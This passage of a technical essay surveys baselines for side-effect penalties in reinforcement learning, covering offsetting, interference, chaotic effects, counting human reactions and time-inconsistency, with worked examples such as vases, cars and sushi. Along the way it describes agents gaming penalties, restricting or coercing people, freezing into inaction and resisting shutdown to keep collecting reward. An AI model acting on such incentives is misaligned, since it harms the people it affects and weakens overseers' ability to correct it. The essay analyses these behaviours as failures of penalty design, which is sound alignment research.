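| Walk to the store (x_CV to x_SV) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
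| **Total if the agent closes the door** | **10** | **20** | **0** |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because the wind would break the vase if the agent did nothing afterwards. It loses these points even if it then closes the door. One step later, the broken vase is the default outcome, so letting it break brings no further penalty. The agent is therefore indifferent between closing the door and leaving it open under a losses-only measure, and does better by leaving it open under an all-changes measure, which penalizes saving the vase as a change from the new default.

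Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help. Closing the door never reduces the stepwise penalty, and if the penalty for opening it exceeds 50 points, the agent stays at home. Under the inaction baseline, the vase is whole in the comparison world at every step, so any penalty above zero makes the agent close the door, and it keeps all 50 points.

Krakovna, posting as Vika, gave a similar example of a car driving from A to B along a straight road. Once the car accelerates, it keeps its speed by default, so a no-op takes it through a red light and into a pedestrian. With a stepwise penalty, the agent loses points for the collision when it accelerates, even if it later brakes. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent would probably lose points for stopping. Under the inaction baseline, the car is still at A and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason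 to stop at the light.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong objected that the example shows a need for more knowledge of what matters, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon that flies off the road is not. Krakovna answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo both effects, and that the deviation measure should weigh them. She argued that relative reachability and attainable utility would give the pedestrian more weight, because hitting a pedestrian removes more options.

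### Task effects and by-products

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the conveyor belt are both cases of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, and the wind in the house is a by-product, so closing the door is good. The purpose of the conveyor belt task is to save the vase, so putting it back is bad.

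None of the three baselines captures this distinction, because none depends on the task. Suppose the agent's task in the same house is to air the hall. Closing the door immediately would defeat that purpose, but the penalty would be the same as before, because the states, the no-op and the baselines have not changed. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door in both cases if the deviation measure counts the open door, whereas the stepwise baseline gives it no such reason in either.

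The starting-state baseline happens to give the right incentive for both vases, because each is whole at the start. But it also leads the agent to interfere, as Krakovna's post notes.

The deviation measure can also help. Krakovna and colleagues found in 2019 that with undiscounted, losses-only relative reachability, even the inaction baseline caused no offsetting on the conveyor belt. In the house, the agent loses options if the wind breaks the vase, so it has a reason to close the door. But this measure ignores reversible changes, so the agent could leave the door open all day in calm weather without a penalty, even if strangers might walk in.

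### Rewarding the agent while the task stays done

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the task's effects. The designer rewards the agent at every step when the vase is off the belt, instead of just once for taking it off. They argue that a task reward can't be expected to cover everything the agent should leave alone, but it should cover what the task is meant to achieve.

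In the earlier example, with a single reward of 50 points and a penalty of 2 points per step, the agent ended with 14 points if it kept the vase safe for 18 steps and 44 if it put the vase back after 3. If the designer instead spreads the 50 points evenly over the 18 steps, the agent earns about 2.8 points per step. Keeping the vase safe for all 18 steps still leaves the agent with 14 points, but putting it back after 3 leaves the agent with about 2.3, because the reward stops when the penalty does.

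The reward per step has to be larger than the penalty per step. Krakovna and colleagues use a reward of 1 in their example, but if the penalty were 2, the agent would do best by never touching the vase. The designer therefore has to know roughly how large the penalty will be once the task is finished.

The proposal also works only for effects the designer thought of. Lindner and colleagues point out that in all but simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence. An AI that earns points for every step a house is standing won't demolish it, but it can still reduce its penalty by keeping the owner out, since the reward doesn't depend on anybody living there. The designer could add a reward for each step the owner lives in the house, but the owner's new job nearby and the change in local traffic would still count only as deviations.

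### Restarting the baseline after each reward

If the designer can't reward the agent in this way, Krakovna suggests a hybrid of the inaction and stepwise baselines. It starts as the inaction baseline, but whenever the agent earns a task reward, the program restarts the comparison from the current state. The baseline is then the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since its last reward.

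In the vase example, the agent earns its 50 points and the baseline restarts with the vase safe on the floor. Suppose the agent loses 2 points once for the rescue. If it keeps the vase safe, it ends with 48 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt after 3 steps, the world differs from the new baseline for the remaining 15 steps, so the agent loses another 30 points and ends with 18. In the door example, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the store, so the door in the baseline is still closed when the agent decides whether to close the real one.

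Inaction rollouts are still needed each time the baseline restarts and when the episode ends. Without them, an agent could avoid the penalty by leaving the door open and reaching the store before the wind broke the vase.

This baseline's weakness is that a restart includes by-products as well as task effects. Suppose the agent has to come home after the store and the wind won't break the vase until evening. The agent receives its reward at the store, so the baseline restarts there with the door open. The rollout at that point penalizes the agent for the future damage, but as with the stepwise baseline, the agent can't recover the lost points by closing the door when it gets home.

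Krakovna assumes that task rewards are sparse and contain no shaping terms, which are small rewards that designers add for progress towards a goal. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would restart each time and become the stepwise baseline. A designer who added a point for each meter the agent moved towards the store would therefore remove its reason to close the door.

### Removing the dependence on time

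The inaction baseline also makes learning harder because, unlike the stepwise baseline, it isn't Markov. An agent standing beside a rescued vase may be in the same state at step 3 and step 10, but the vase in the baseline is whole at step 3 and broken at step 10. The penalty therefore differs between the two steps, and an agent that keeps one estimate for each state can't learn both values.

The most direct solution is to include the step number in the state. Conveyor belt episodes last 20 steps, so the agent would have up to 20 times as many states to learn about.

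Krakovna suggests two alternatives. In one, the program simulates inaction from the start, picks one state from this rollout and uses it as the baseline. In the other, the program applies a single penalty at the beginning, based on the difference between the outcomes of the agent's policy and of inaction. A reader asked how a penalty that depends on the whole policy would make learning easier. Krakovna answered that the program could choose a random number N, simulate both policies for N steps and compare the final states. Unlike inaction rollouts, this requires a complete model of the environment.

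She concludes that a Markov version of the inaction baseline could meet all her criteria if the task reward is well specified. However, using a single baseline state can again reward the agent for interfering. In the sushi restaurant, the program might pick a state from before the human has eaten. The dish would then be uneaten in the baseline throughout the episode, so the agent would have the same reason to take it as it does under the starting-state baseline. Longer episodes make such a choice less likely, but they also give the agent more steps over which to benefit from taking the dish.

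### The cost of a continuing reward

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh later harm. If a safe vase brings a penalty of 2 points per step and a reward of 3, the agent will accept further damage worth up to 1 point per step to keep the vase safe. If the designer is unsure of the penalty and sets the reward at 10, the agent will accept damage worth up to 8 points per step.

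This applies only to harm that the agent can't separate from the finished task. If the agent earns the same reward for putting the vase on either of two shelves, and only one of them blocks a fire exit, a penalty that counts the blocked exit still leads the agent to choose the other shelf. When the harm is unavoidable, the designer has to balance the reward against the penalty, as with any side-effect penalty.

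The objection that many tasks have no finished state is harder to answer. An AI system that runs a chemical plant earns reward for its production rate, and its task never ends. The designer could instead reward it for the amount of product in stock, but the system would then have a reason to stop customers from using the product. Restarting the baseline doesn't help either, because the system earns reward at almost every step, so the hybrid turns into the stepwise baseline.

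A continuing reward can cause a similar problem even when the task has a finished state. An agent that earns a point for every step that a cake is on the table has a reason to stop people from eating it. The formal test for interference would not detect this, because it sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the penalty.

Lindner and colleagues also object that rewarding the agent at every step gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. An agent rewarded once for rescuing the vase has nothing more to earn afterward, but one that receives 2.8 points of reward and 2 points of penalty per step would lose about 0.8 points for every step it was switched off. This assumes that the reward stops at shutdown, although the vase would stay safe without the agent. A designer could credit the agent for the remaining steps when switching it off, but would have to predict how long the task would stay done.

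### Later attempts at a better baseline

Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting remained unsolved and called for a new baseline. Their suggestion requires a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. It would let the agent undo any effect except the direct consequences of the goal state. In the conveyor belt example, the vase stays whole because it is off the belt, so the agent would have to leave it alone. The vase at home breaks because the door is open, not because the agent is at the store, so the agent could still close the door.

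This resembles the earlier proposal by Taylor and her co-authors to exempt the consequences of success, and shares its difficulty with harmful consequences, such as the collapse of a badly designed house. It also requires someone to supply the graph. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

They also criticize inaction rollouts, in which an agent that jumps can't plan its landing, and suggest rollouts in which the agent continues with its current policy. With this change and a losses-only measure, the agent in the door example would lose 10 points for opening the door if it planned to leave it open, but nothing if it planned to close it. However, this change can bring back harmful offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a single reward for locking a gate, and a locked gate counts as a loss of options. The agent would lose points if it planned to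 leave the gate locked, but none if it planned to unlock it.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, studied penalties whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give the penalty for one step as

γ · d(Sₜ₊₁; S′ₜ₊₁) − d(Sₜ; S′ₜ)

The agent loses points when it moves away from the baseline and gets them back when it returns. The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum. Since the agent and the baseline start in the same state, the total penalty over T steps is γᵀ · d(S_T; S′_T).

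With the inaction baseline and no discounting, this gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also to put the vase back on the belt. If a rescued vase has a penalty of 2 points, the agent ends with 48 points for keeping it safe and 50 for putting it back. Offsetting gains the agent only 2 points however long the episode lasts, compared with 30 points in the 20-step example where the penalty applies at every step. A continuing reward for keeping the vase safe could therefore be much smaller. About 0.14 points per safe step, on top of the 50 points, would be enough to make the agent keep the vase safe for 18 steps rather than put it back after 3. A smaller reward would be less likely to outweigh other harm, and the agent would lose less of it by being shut down.

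Naiff and Goel suggest limiting offsetting by having the agent plan a fixed number of steps ahead and compare the result with inaction over the same period. The agent can then undo recent effects, such as leaving a door open on the way to get groceries, but has no reason to undo changes from long ago that people may have come to rely on. In the belt example, suppose 4 steps of the period remain after the rescue. At 2 points per step, keeping the vase safe has a penalty of 8, and putting it back after 3 steps has a penalty of 6. The agent still gains by undoing its work, but only 2 points. However, a shorter period lets the agent ignore more of its delayed effects, including a vase that breaks just after the period ends.

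*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats the agent as if it will learn its true objective only after a delay, and scores it by how well it could then pursue a range of plausible objectives. This score would favor both closing the door and keeping the rescued vase safe, since a whole vase is useful for more objectives than a broken one. But if the score includes no comparison with a default, it could also favor taking the sushi, unless the plausible objectives gave enough weight to the human having lunch.

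More recent work still uses inaction as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the field's usual baseline as the agent taking no action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise version because it doesn't penalize the same action repeatedly and gives inaction a penalty of zero. Neither reason addresses the door example, in which the agent gets no penalty for standing outside while the wind breaks the vase.

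## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines require a definition of what it means for the agent to do nothing. This was easy in the gridworlds, where an agent that takes the no-op stands still and everything else carries on as usual. But if the agent is driving a car, doing nothing can be its most destructive option.

### A no-op that crashes the car

Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent took a no-op at any point, the car would crash and spill any coffee in it. The stepwise baseline therefore includes the spilled coffee, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

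The incentive can be even worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the deviation measure is attainable utility with two goals, to keep driving and to have clean seats. Each is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't. After a no-op, both are worth 0. The table compares the no-op default with a better one that Krakovna and colleagues suggested, following the road.

| Action | Deviation from a no-op, losses only | Deviation from a no-op, all changes | Deviation from following the road, either measure |
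|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and keep the coffee in the cup | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steer and spill the coffee | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing and crash | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is the no-op, a penalty that counts only losses is 0 for all three actions. A penalty that counts all changes is largest for careful driving, and the agent can halve it by spilling the coffee, because this makes the car more like the wreck that the no-op would lead to.

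Inaction rollouts don't help here. In the rollout that follows careful steering, the agent stops steering and crashes at the next bend. If that bend is one step away, both simulated futures contain a wreck from then on, so a comparison at any later step gives 0 for every action. Averaging over all future steps with γ = 0.99 divides the figures in the all-changes column by 100.

The inaction baseline can fail in the same way. It works if the car is parked when the agent starts, because the car in the comparison world stays parked. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving. If the agent then did nothing, the car would crash at the first bend, so the comparison world contains a wreck from that point on. After that, a losses-only penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid a crash. Under an all-changes penalty, safe driving departs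 from the baseline at every step, so, as with the vase on the conveyor belt, the agent can reduce its penalty by later crashing the car.

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that inaction is safe for a cleaning robot but not in tasks that need continuous control. Experts could design a safe default for such a task, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Krakovna and colleagues likewise expected a default such as "following the road" to be hard to define without reference to the task. In the comments on Vika's 2020 post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to serve as the default at each step. The penalty would then measure how far the agent departs from ordinary behavior. The designer would still have to make sure the simple policy was safe, because the penalty wouldn't penalize the agent for repeating any bad habit that policy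 had learned.

### When every action changes everything

Even a harmless no-op causes problems as a baseline in a chaotic environment, where tiny disturbances grow until they affect almost everything. An agent that walks across a room disturbs the air, and a year later the weather may be different as a result. Since every action leads to a very different world, the agent does best by not acting at all unless the penalty's weight β is small. Lindner and colleagues call this an inaction incentive. If the designer lowers β until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage.

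Suppose the deviation measure counts how many of 100 towns have different weather in the two worlds on one day next year. It rains in each town on 30% of days. If the agent's movements reshuffle the weather, a town has rain in exactly one of the two worlds with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so 42 towns differ on average. A broken vase adds one to the count. The task is worth 50 points, and a shortcut that breaks the vase earns the agent 2 more.

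| What the agent does | Total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Takes the careful route | 50 − 42β |
| Takes the shortcut | 52 − 43β |

The agent prefers the careful route over the shortcut only if β is more than 2, and over doing nothing only if β is less than about 1.19, so no value of β makes it choose the careful route. Using the same random seed for both worlds wouldn't help either, because the agent's own movement changes the weather.

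Lindner and colleagues add that sensitivity matters mainly for typical actions, which an agent needs for many different tasks. If only firing a weapon had such wide effects, a large penalty for it would hardly get in the way of ordinary work, whereas a large penalty for moving around would.

A more capable agent has a stronger incentive for inaction. An agent with a crude model of physics predicts no change in the weather and receives no penalty, while one with a powerful physics engine predicts all 42 differences and is penalized for them. Designers can't sensibly fix this by making the agent worse at prediction, because it must predict side effects to avoid them.

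Armstrong and Levinstein recommended describing the world with coarser variables. An online shop that forecasts demand, for example, doesn't need to model each potential customer. Lindner and colleagues see two limits to this. Some chaotic effects, such as changes in the weather, remain visible in coarse variables. An advanced AI system might also change its representation of the world to improve its predictions, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse the variables are.

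Lindner and colleagues find it more promising to compare probabilities instead of two particular courses of events, which is another of Armstrong and Levinstein's ideas. In the example, the chance of rain in each town is 30% whether or not the agent moves, so the difference is 0. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way. The comparison has to average over disturbances that don't come from the agent. If the agent could predict all of them, every chance of rain would be 0 or 1 and the 42 differences would return.

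Comparing probabilities also helps with a question that Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Krakovna. He accepted that an accidental change in next year's weather probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but a hurricane deliberately sent towards a major city should. He asked what distinguishes the two apart from how much people care. One difference is that sending the hurricane might raise the chance of one in that city from 1% to nearly 100%, while changing the weather by accident, such as by walking across a room, leaves it at 1%. But an agent that arranged a sunny day for the city could change the probabilities just as much. Krakovna answered that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value.

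### How to count people's reactions

People respond to what an agent does, and the designer has to decide whether their responses count as the agent's impact. Turner examined this in 2018 as the problem of "clinginess". He called an agent clingy if it stops both itself and other people from having certain effects.

His example was a forest fire in California. An agent could light the fire, persuade someone to light it, say something that happens to lead someone to light it, or set off a long chain of events that ends with a fire. If the agent could predict everything, it would know in each case that there will be a fire only if it acts. A comparison with inaction would therefore count all of these fires as the agent's effect. This gives the agent a reason to guard against whatever other people might do as a result of its actions, which it could do by restricting them.

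Turner wanted a comparison that picks out only the effects for which the agent is responsible. Let effects(h, m) be the set of side effects that follow when people behave according to h and the agent follows plan m, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The simple comparison is

effects(h, m) − effects(h, ∅)

Here people may behave differently in the two worlds because they react to the agent, and every difference counts as the agent's effect. His first correction was to work out how people would behave after seeing the agent carry out its plan, which we can call h′, and to use this behavior in both worlds:

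effects(h′, m) − effects(h′, ∅)

If someone sees the robot at work and decides to break a window, the window is broken in both worlds and isn't the robot's effect. This fails when the person can act only because of something the robot did. Suppose the robot pushes a vase within reach and the person then breaks it. In the comparison world the robot hasn't moved the vase, so the person can't break it, and the breakage again counts as the robot's effect. Turner therefore repeated the comparison at every step, much as the stepwise baseline does, so that the person's later decision no longer counted as the robot's effect.

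This removes the incentive to restrict people but creates an incentive to coerce them. If people's reactions don't count, an agent can avoid the penalty for an action by getting a person to carry it out, through threats or more direct coercion. Turner found no neutral way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it after the agent has acted. He suspected that any solution would need difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

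Krakovna agreed that acting through people could be very bad, and added that an agent might also channel its impact through chains of events too complicated to model. But she doubted that counting reactions must lead an agent to restrict people, because preventing everyone from reacting is itself a large effect. The agent might instead learn from the penalty not to influence people unduly. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count this as an effect without creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

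She saw a conflict between the two inaction baselines. The stepwise version probably avoids offsetting but lets the agent act through people, while the ordinary version guards against acting through people but not against offsetting. If an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, the ordinary baseline is a world without people. Everything people do afterwards differs from that baseline, so the agent could reduce its penalty by stopping them.

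In a later exchange, Krakovna pointed out that adding inaction rollouts to the stepwise baseline makes the penalty for an action include how people will react to it, but their reactions are part of the baseline from the next step on.

Suppose a robot has to replace a pipe in an apartment building, and the deviation measure counts the residents whose day the robot changes. Drilling at 7 a.m. would bring ten residents downstairs to complain, and drilling at noon would bring two. How the designer counts these reactions affects the robot's choices.

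- With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot loses 10 points for drilling at 7 a.m. and 2 for drilling at noon, so it has a reason to wait. Once the two residents are on their way down, locking the stairwell would change their day again and add to the penalty.
- With the inaction baseline, the two residents are at home in the comparison world. If the penalty applies for every minute they are elsewhere, the robot can reduce it by locking the stairwell before they get down.
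- If reactions don't count, the robot has no reason to wait until noon. It could also talk a resident into knocking down a wall that would otherwise add to its own penalty.

Krakovna distinguished between choosing a first action that provokes less reaction, as the robot does by waiting until noon, and suppressing reactions afterwards. She considered the first desirable because the same property discourages the agent from relying on other people or on complicated chains of events to do its damage. Turner agreed that it was good when done the way a reasonable person would do it, but he worried about an agent that restricts people's reactions in advance as much as it can, as the house-building AI could by fitting its lock before finishing the house. Rollouts give an agent a reason to behave in both ways, and the penalty distinguishes considerate behavior from controlling behavior only by how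 much each one changes.

### What happens by default and what ought to happen

When the default outcome is a crash or a death, it seems wrong to use it as a standard at all. One reader of Vika's post, adamShimi, wanted the penalty to depend on how good the default is, explaining that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing.

Krakovna answered that the baseline describes only what happens by default. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no incentive to interfere with them. She compared doing nothing to never having been deployed. If someone dies while the agent is switched off, that death isn't part of the agent's impact on the world. She thought part of the reader's intuition came from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain if he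 spoke of someone dying while he did nothing. Turner objected that nobody had said how the designer would know what should happen.

The dispute resembles the one in moral philosophy over whether causing harm is worse than letting it happen. On Krakovna's account, a side-effect penalty applies to harm the agent causes but not to harm it merely lets happen. This distinction is natural for a robot standing beside a conveyor belt but less so for a driver, because most people would say that a driver who lets go of the wheel causes the crash, even though letting go is a no-op.

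The choice of baseline also affects whether the agent counts as causing a harm or letting it happen. In Krakovna's example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light, the agent causes the pedestrian's death under the inaction baseline, because the car would otherwise still be parked. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent lets the death happen once the car is moving.

A 2025 experiment shows how much a penalty can discourage an agent from preventing harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* used a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can smash vats that are next to it, and a person may be trapped in one of them. The penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages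 the losses over a set of random goals:

penalty = (1/N) Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

The table gives the share of trapped people the agent rescued over the last 100 training episodes.

| Where the person is | Task reward only | With the side-effect penalty | With the penalty and an empathy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a vat on the direct route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| In a vat away from the direct route | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
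| In one of several vats, with a detour needed to spare the others | 3.5% | 0% | 99.7% |

Without a penalty, the agent rescued the person on the direct route only because the vat was in its way. The penalty almost eliminated these rescues. If the agent does nothing, the person stays trapped, so the agent is penalized for smashing the vat but not for leaving the person there. The penalty worked as intended when all the vats were empty. In the basic version of the gridworld, 99.5% of empty vats survived with the penalty, compared with 3.8% without it.

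The researchers then added a reward for improving the other person's situation:

empathy = (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅))

Here s_other is the state from the other person's position. The agent estimates the value of that state from its own experience, which includes getting stuck in vats. The no-op is still the point of comparison, but the agent now gains by improving on it.

This reward creates an incentive to interfere under Krakovna and colleagues' formal definition, because an agent that rescues the person gets more reward than one that does nothing, even with the task reward set to zero. Nobody would object to the rescue, but the agent judges other people's interests by how well it could pursue random goals in their position. It could therefore also have a reason to move someone who was happy where they were.

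### What people expected the agent to do

In a discussion with Krakovna, Rohin Shah, who led the study that inferred people's preferences from the state of a room, suggested measuring an agent's impact on a person against what that person expected the agent to do.

His test case was driving among other cars. The stepwise baseline compares each of the other drivers with one who falls into a coma at the wheel. In that imagined world, crashes are everywhere and you are stuck in traffic, so every driver who keeps driving has a huge impact on you. If you instead compare drivers with what you expected them to do, normal driving has almost no impact, while falling into a coma and causing an accident has a large one. This second comparison is much closer to how people talk about impact.

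Krakovna suggested that the ordinary inaction baseline would compare the other driver with one who had never left the garage. Shah replied that the roads in the comparison world would then always be empty, so everyone who kept you from driving at 120 mph would count as affecting you. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has a definite first step.

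Krakovna's main objection was that expectations require a lot of information from people and may not be well defined. Someone can be surprised by another person's behavior and still think they should have expected it. Shah acknowledged that he saw no clear way to program his baseline. He offered it as an account of what people would call an impact and had no strong opinion on which baseline would best prevent a catastrophe.

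Measuring side effects against what people expect would give sensible results in the cases so far. A passenger expects the car to follow the road with the coffee still in the cup, so spilling it would count as a side effect. Diners expect a robot to leave their food alone, and someone who sends a robot to rescue a vase expects the vase to stay whole. The agent would have no reason to take the sushi or put the vase back. However, a clumsy robot whose owners had come to expect breakages could break things without a penalty. An agent might also gain by lowering people's expectations before it acted, for example by announcing that it would probably damage the floor.

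### A safe default for each action

Chen's (2026) working paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers agents that send email or make payments. It proposes charging them a toll, similar to an insurance premium, for each action with lasting effects outside the system. The paper compares every action with a "safe default" that serves the same intention but commits the user to as little as possible.

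| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated trade |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed change without making it |

The toll for action a is

c(a) = ρ(L after a) − ρ(L after a⁰)

where a⁰ is the safe default, L is the eventual loss and ρ is a measure of risk. This is a stepwise comparison, since it replaces only the current action. But the agent follows the same fixed policy after both actions, whereas an inaction rollout assumes that it stops acting. On the winding road, a suitable policy would keep steering in both futures, and the spilled coffee would show up in the difference.

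The contract fixes the defaults in advance. If the company operating the agent could choose them after seeing the toll, it could pick a risky default that makes the toll for almost any action look small, just as spilling coffee incurs no toll when the default is a crash.

If the toll is negative, Chen sets the charge to zero. Suppose risk is measured by average loss, and an agent wants to email customers the wrong price. The average loss is $40 if it sends the email and $1 if it saves a draft, so the charge is $39. If the agent later wants to send a correction, the average loss is $5 if it sends the correction and $40 if it leaves it in the drafts folder. The toll is −$35, so the charge is $0. Unlike an all-changes penalty, this scheme doesn't discourage the correction. But the agent gets none of the $39 back, so the charge alone gives it no reason to undo its mistake, as with the open door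 under a losses-only measure.

In this scheme, the program may carry out the default as well as use it for comparison. The agent has a budget for tolls, and if an action might exceed what is left, the program blocks it, carries out the safe default instead, or asks a human. Saving a draft is safe for a sales message but unsafe for an urgent warning about a gas leak, so a fixed list of defaults would need exceptions for such cases. Chen proves properties of the scheme and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

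### The world without the agent as a yardstick

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also make a comparison with a world where the agent isn't deployed, but for a different purpose. They add a separate set of transition probabilities for that world to the Markov decision process. Doing nothing is then no longer one of the agent's actions, so an unsafe no-op can't distort the comparison.

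They define the baseline value, V∅, as the total discounted reward that the designer could expect in that world according to the designer's true preferences. An agent whose performance is below V∅ has made things worse. To say how much worse, they use a second reference value, V⊥, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to anything people want. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

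V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In their gridworld example, V⊥ is 0 and V∅ is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the world's already favorable state, and the other 3.7 from improvements that people go on making. An agent that froze the world in its starting state would therefore achieve 4.1. It would have destroyed nothing, but by this definition its performance would be catastrophic to a degree of 0.47. A starting-state baseline pushes an agent towards this result by giving it an incentive to interfere.

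A side-effect penalty makes the world without the agent a target, because the agent loses points for any difference from that world, even an improvement. Marklund and his co-authors compare only the values of the two worlds. For example, the human's lunch might be worth 5 points in the sushi restaurant, and an unbroken vase might be worth 3 on the conveyor belt.

| What the agent does | Value without the agent | Value with the agent |
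|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi alone | 5 | 5 |
| Takes the sushi | 5 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | 0 | 3 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 0 | 0 |

An agent scored by the difference between the two values has no reason to take the sushi or to put the vase back, because returning to the baseline gains it nothing when the baseline is worse. V∅ is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy with the highest V − V∅ is also the one with the highest V. The distance d(Sₜ; S′ₜ) in a side-effect penalty, however, depends on what the agent does, which is why the agent can gain by interfering or offsetting.

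But comparing the values requires the designer's true preferences, and side-effect penalties exist because designers can't write these down in full. Marklund and his co-authors use the two reference values to analyze how badly an agent could perform, and don't propose training an agent on them. If a designer trained an agent on them with a reward function that left out the human's lunch, the agent would get the same score whether it took the sushi or left it on the belt.

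## Incentives to restrict itself, delegate or avoid shutdown

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent could do if it tried, so the agent may reduce its penalty by limiting its own moves, building a second agent to do the work, or making sure that nobody switches it off. The stepwise inaction baseline doesn't remove these incentives by itself, and it makes delegation easier.

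### Paying to have fewer options

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot in a gridworld with two buttons. The robot earns a reward r the first time it stands on the blue button. It is penalized for changes in its attainable utility for one auxiliary goal, which gives 1 point the first time it stands on the red button. The red button earns the robot no reward, but almost every step changes how soon the robot could reach it. The auxiliary goal is worth γⁿ from n steps away, so moving one step closer has a penalty of γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ.

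The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps. It starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three steps of it and ends seven steps away. Within each half of the route the intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty is 2(γ³ − γ⁷). A 46-step detour never comes closer than seven steps to the red button but goes as far as 30 steps away. Its penalty is 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south for a number of turns, an action that takes no time. Suppose the red button is three squares south of the middle of the direct route and the block lasts 12 turns. Once the robot has blocked itself, its fastest way to the red button is to walk to the middle, wait for the block to end and take three steps south, which takes 15 turns. Blocking therefore has a single penalty of γ⁷ − γ¹⁵.

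After that, the robot can walk to the blue button without any penalty. At every point on the way, it could still get back to the middle by the time the block ended. How soon it could press the red button therefore depends only on the time left on the block, which is the same after a step as after a no-op.

The table uses γ = 0.8, r = 3 and a penalty weight of 1. It discounts the reward but adds up the penalties without discounting.

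| What the robot does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the direct route | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Takes the detour | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Blocks southward moves, then takes the direct route | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Without the block, the robot does best by staying where it is. It would give up as much as 0.33 points for the ability to restrict itself. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit its own choices later. Somebody could exploit such an agent by repeatedly taking reward from it in exchange for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

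People sometimes restrict themselves too, for example by leaving their cigarettes at home to avoid temptation. But this robot was never going to move south, and it rules out the move only because the penalty depends on what would happen if it headed for the red button.

Counting only losses doesn't remove the incentive. The agent then gets no penalty for approaching the red button, but it gets a penalty of γ³ − γ⁷, or 0.30, for moving away from it. The block still reduces this penalty to 0.17.

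The other two baselines have the same problem. Under both, the robot in the comparison world stands still, seven steps from the red button. When the real robot is n steps from the button, its penalty is |γⁿ − γ⁷|, and these penalties add up to 1.04 over the direct route. If it could restrict itself so that the red button was always exactly seven turns away, its penalty would be 0.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that self-restriction could sometimes be good, since an agent might keep its penalty low by gaining power only in a narrow, specialized way. For example, a cleaning robot that needs to get into one office might ask for that office's key instead of a master key.

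### Where the incentive comes from

In a second post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong considered whether the inconsistency arises because the stepwise baseline restarts at every step or because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it. He concluded that the second was responsible.

His argument writes the penalty as a function

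f(μ, A, Sₜ, S′ₜ)

where μ stands for the rules of the environment and A for the set of actions the agent can take. Suppose the penalty doesn't depend on A. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, nothing the agent does affects S′ₜ, so f is an ordinary reward for being in certain states. An agent that maximizes an ordinary reward has no reason to limit its later choices. Under the stepwise baseline, S′ₜ depends on the previous state, so f rewards certain pairs of successive states. That is still an ordinary reward, and resetting the baseline does no harm.

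A penalty that adds up differences in air pressure and share prices, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, doesn't depend on which actions are available to the agent. Relative reachability and attainable utility do, because removing an action can change which states the agent could reach or how much reward it could collect. This dependence lets the measures detect lost options, but it also gives the agent a reason to manipulate its options.

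Armstrong added that a designer can describe a robot that can't move south either as having a smaller set of actions or as having the same set but being in an extra state where "south" has the same effect as a no-op. Under the second description, the action set A never changes, so the agent is formally time-consistent, but it would still put itself into that state to reduce its penalty.

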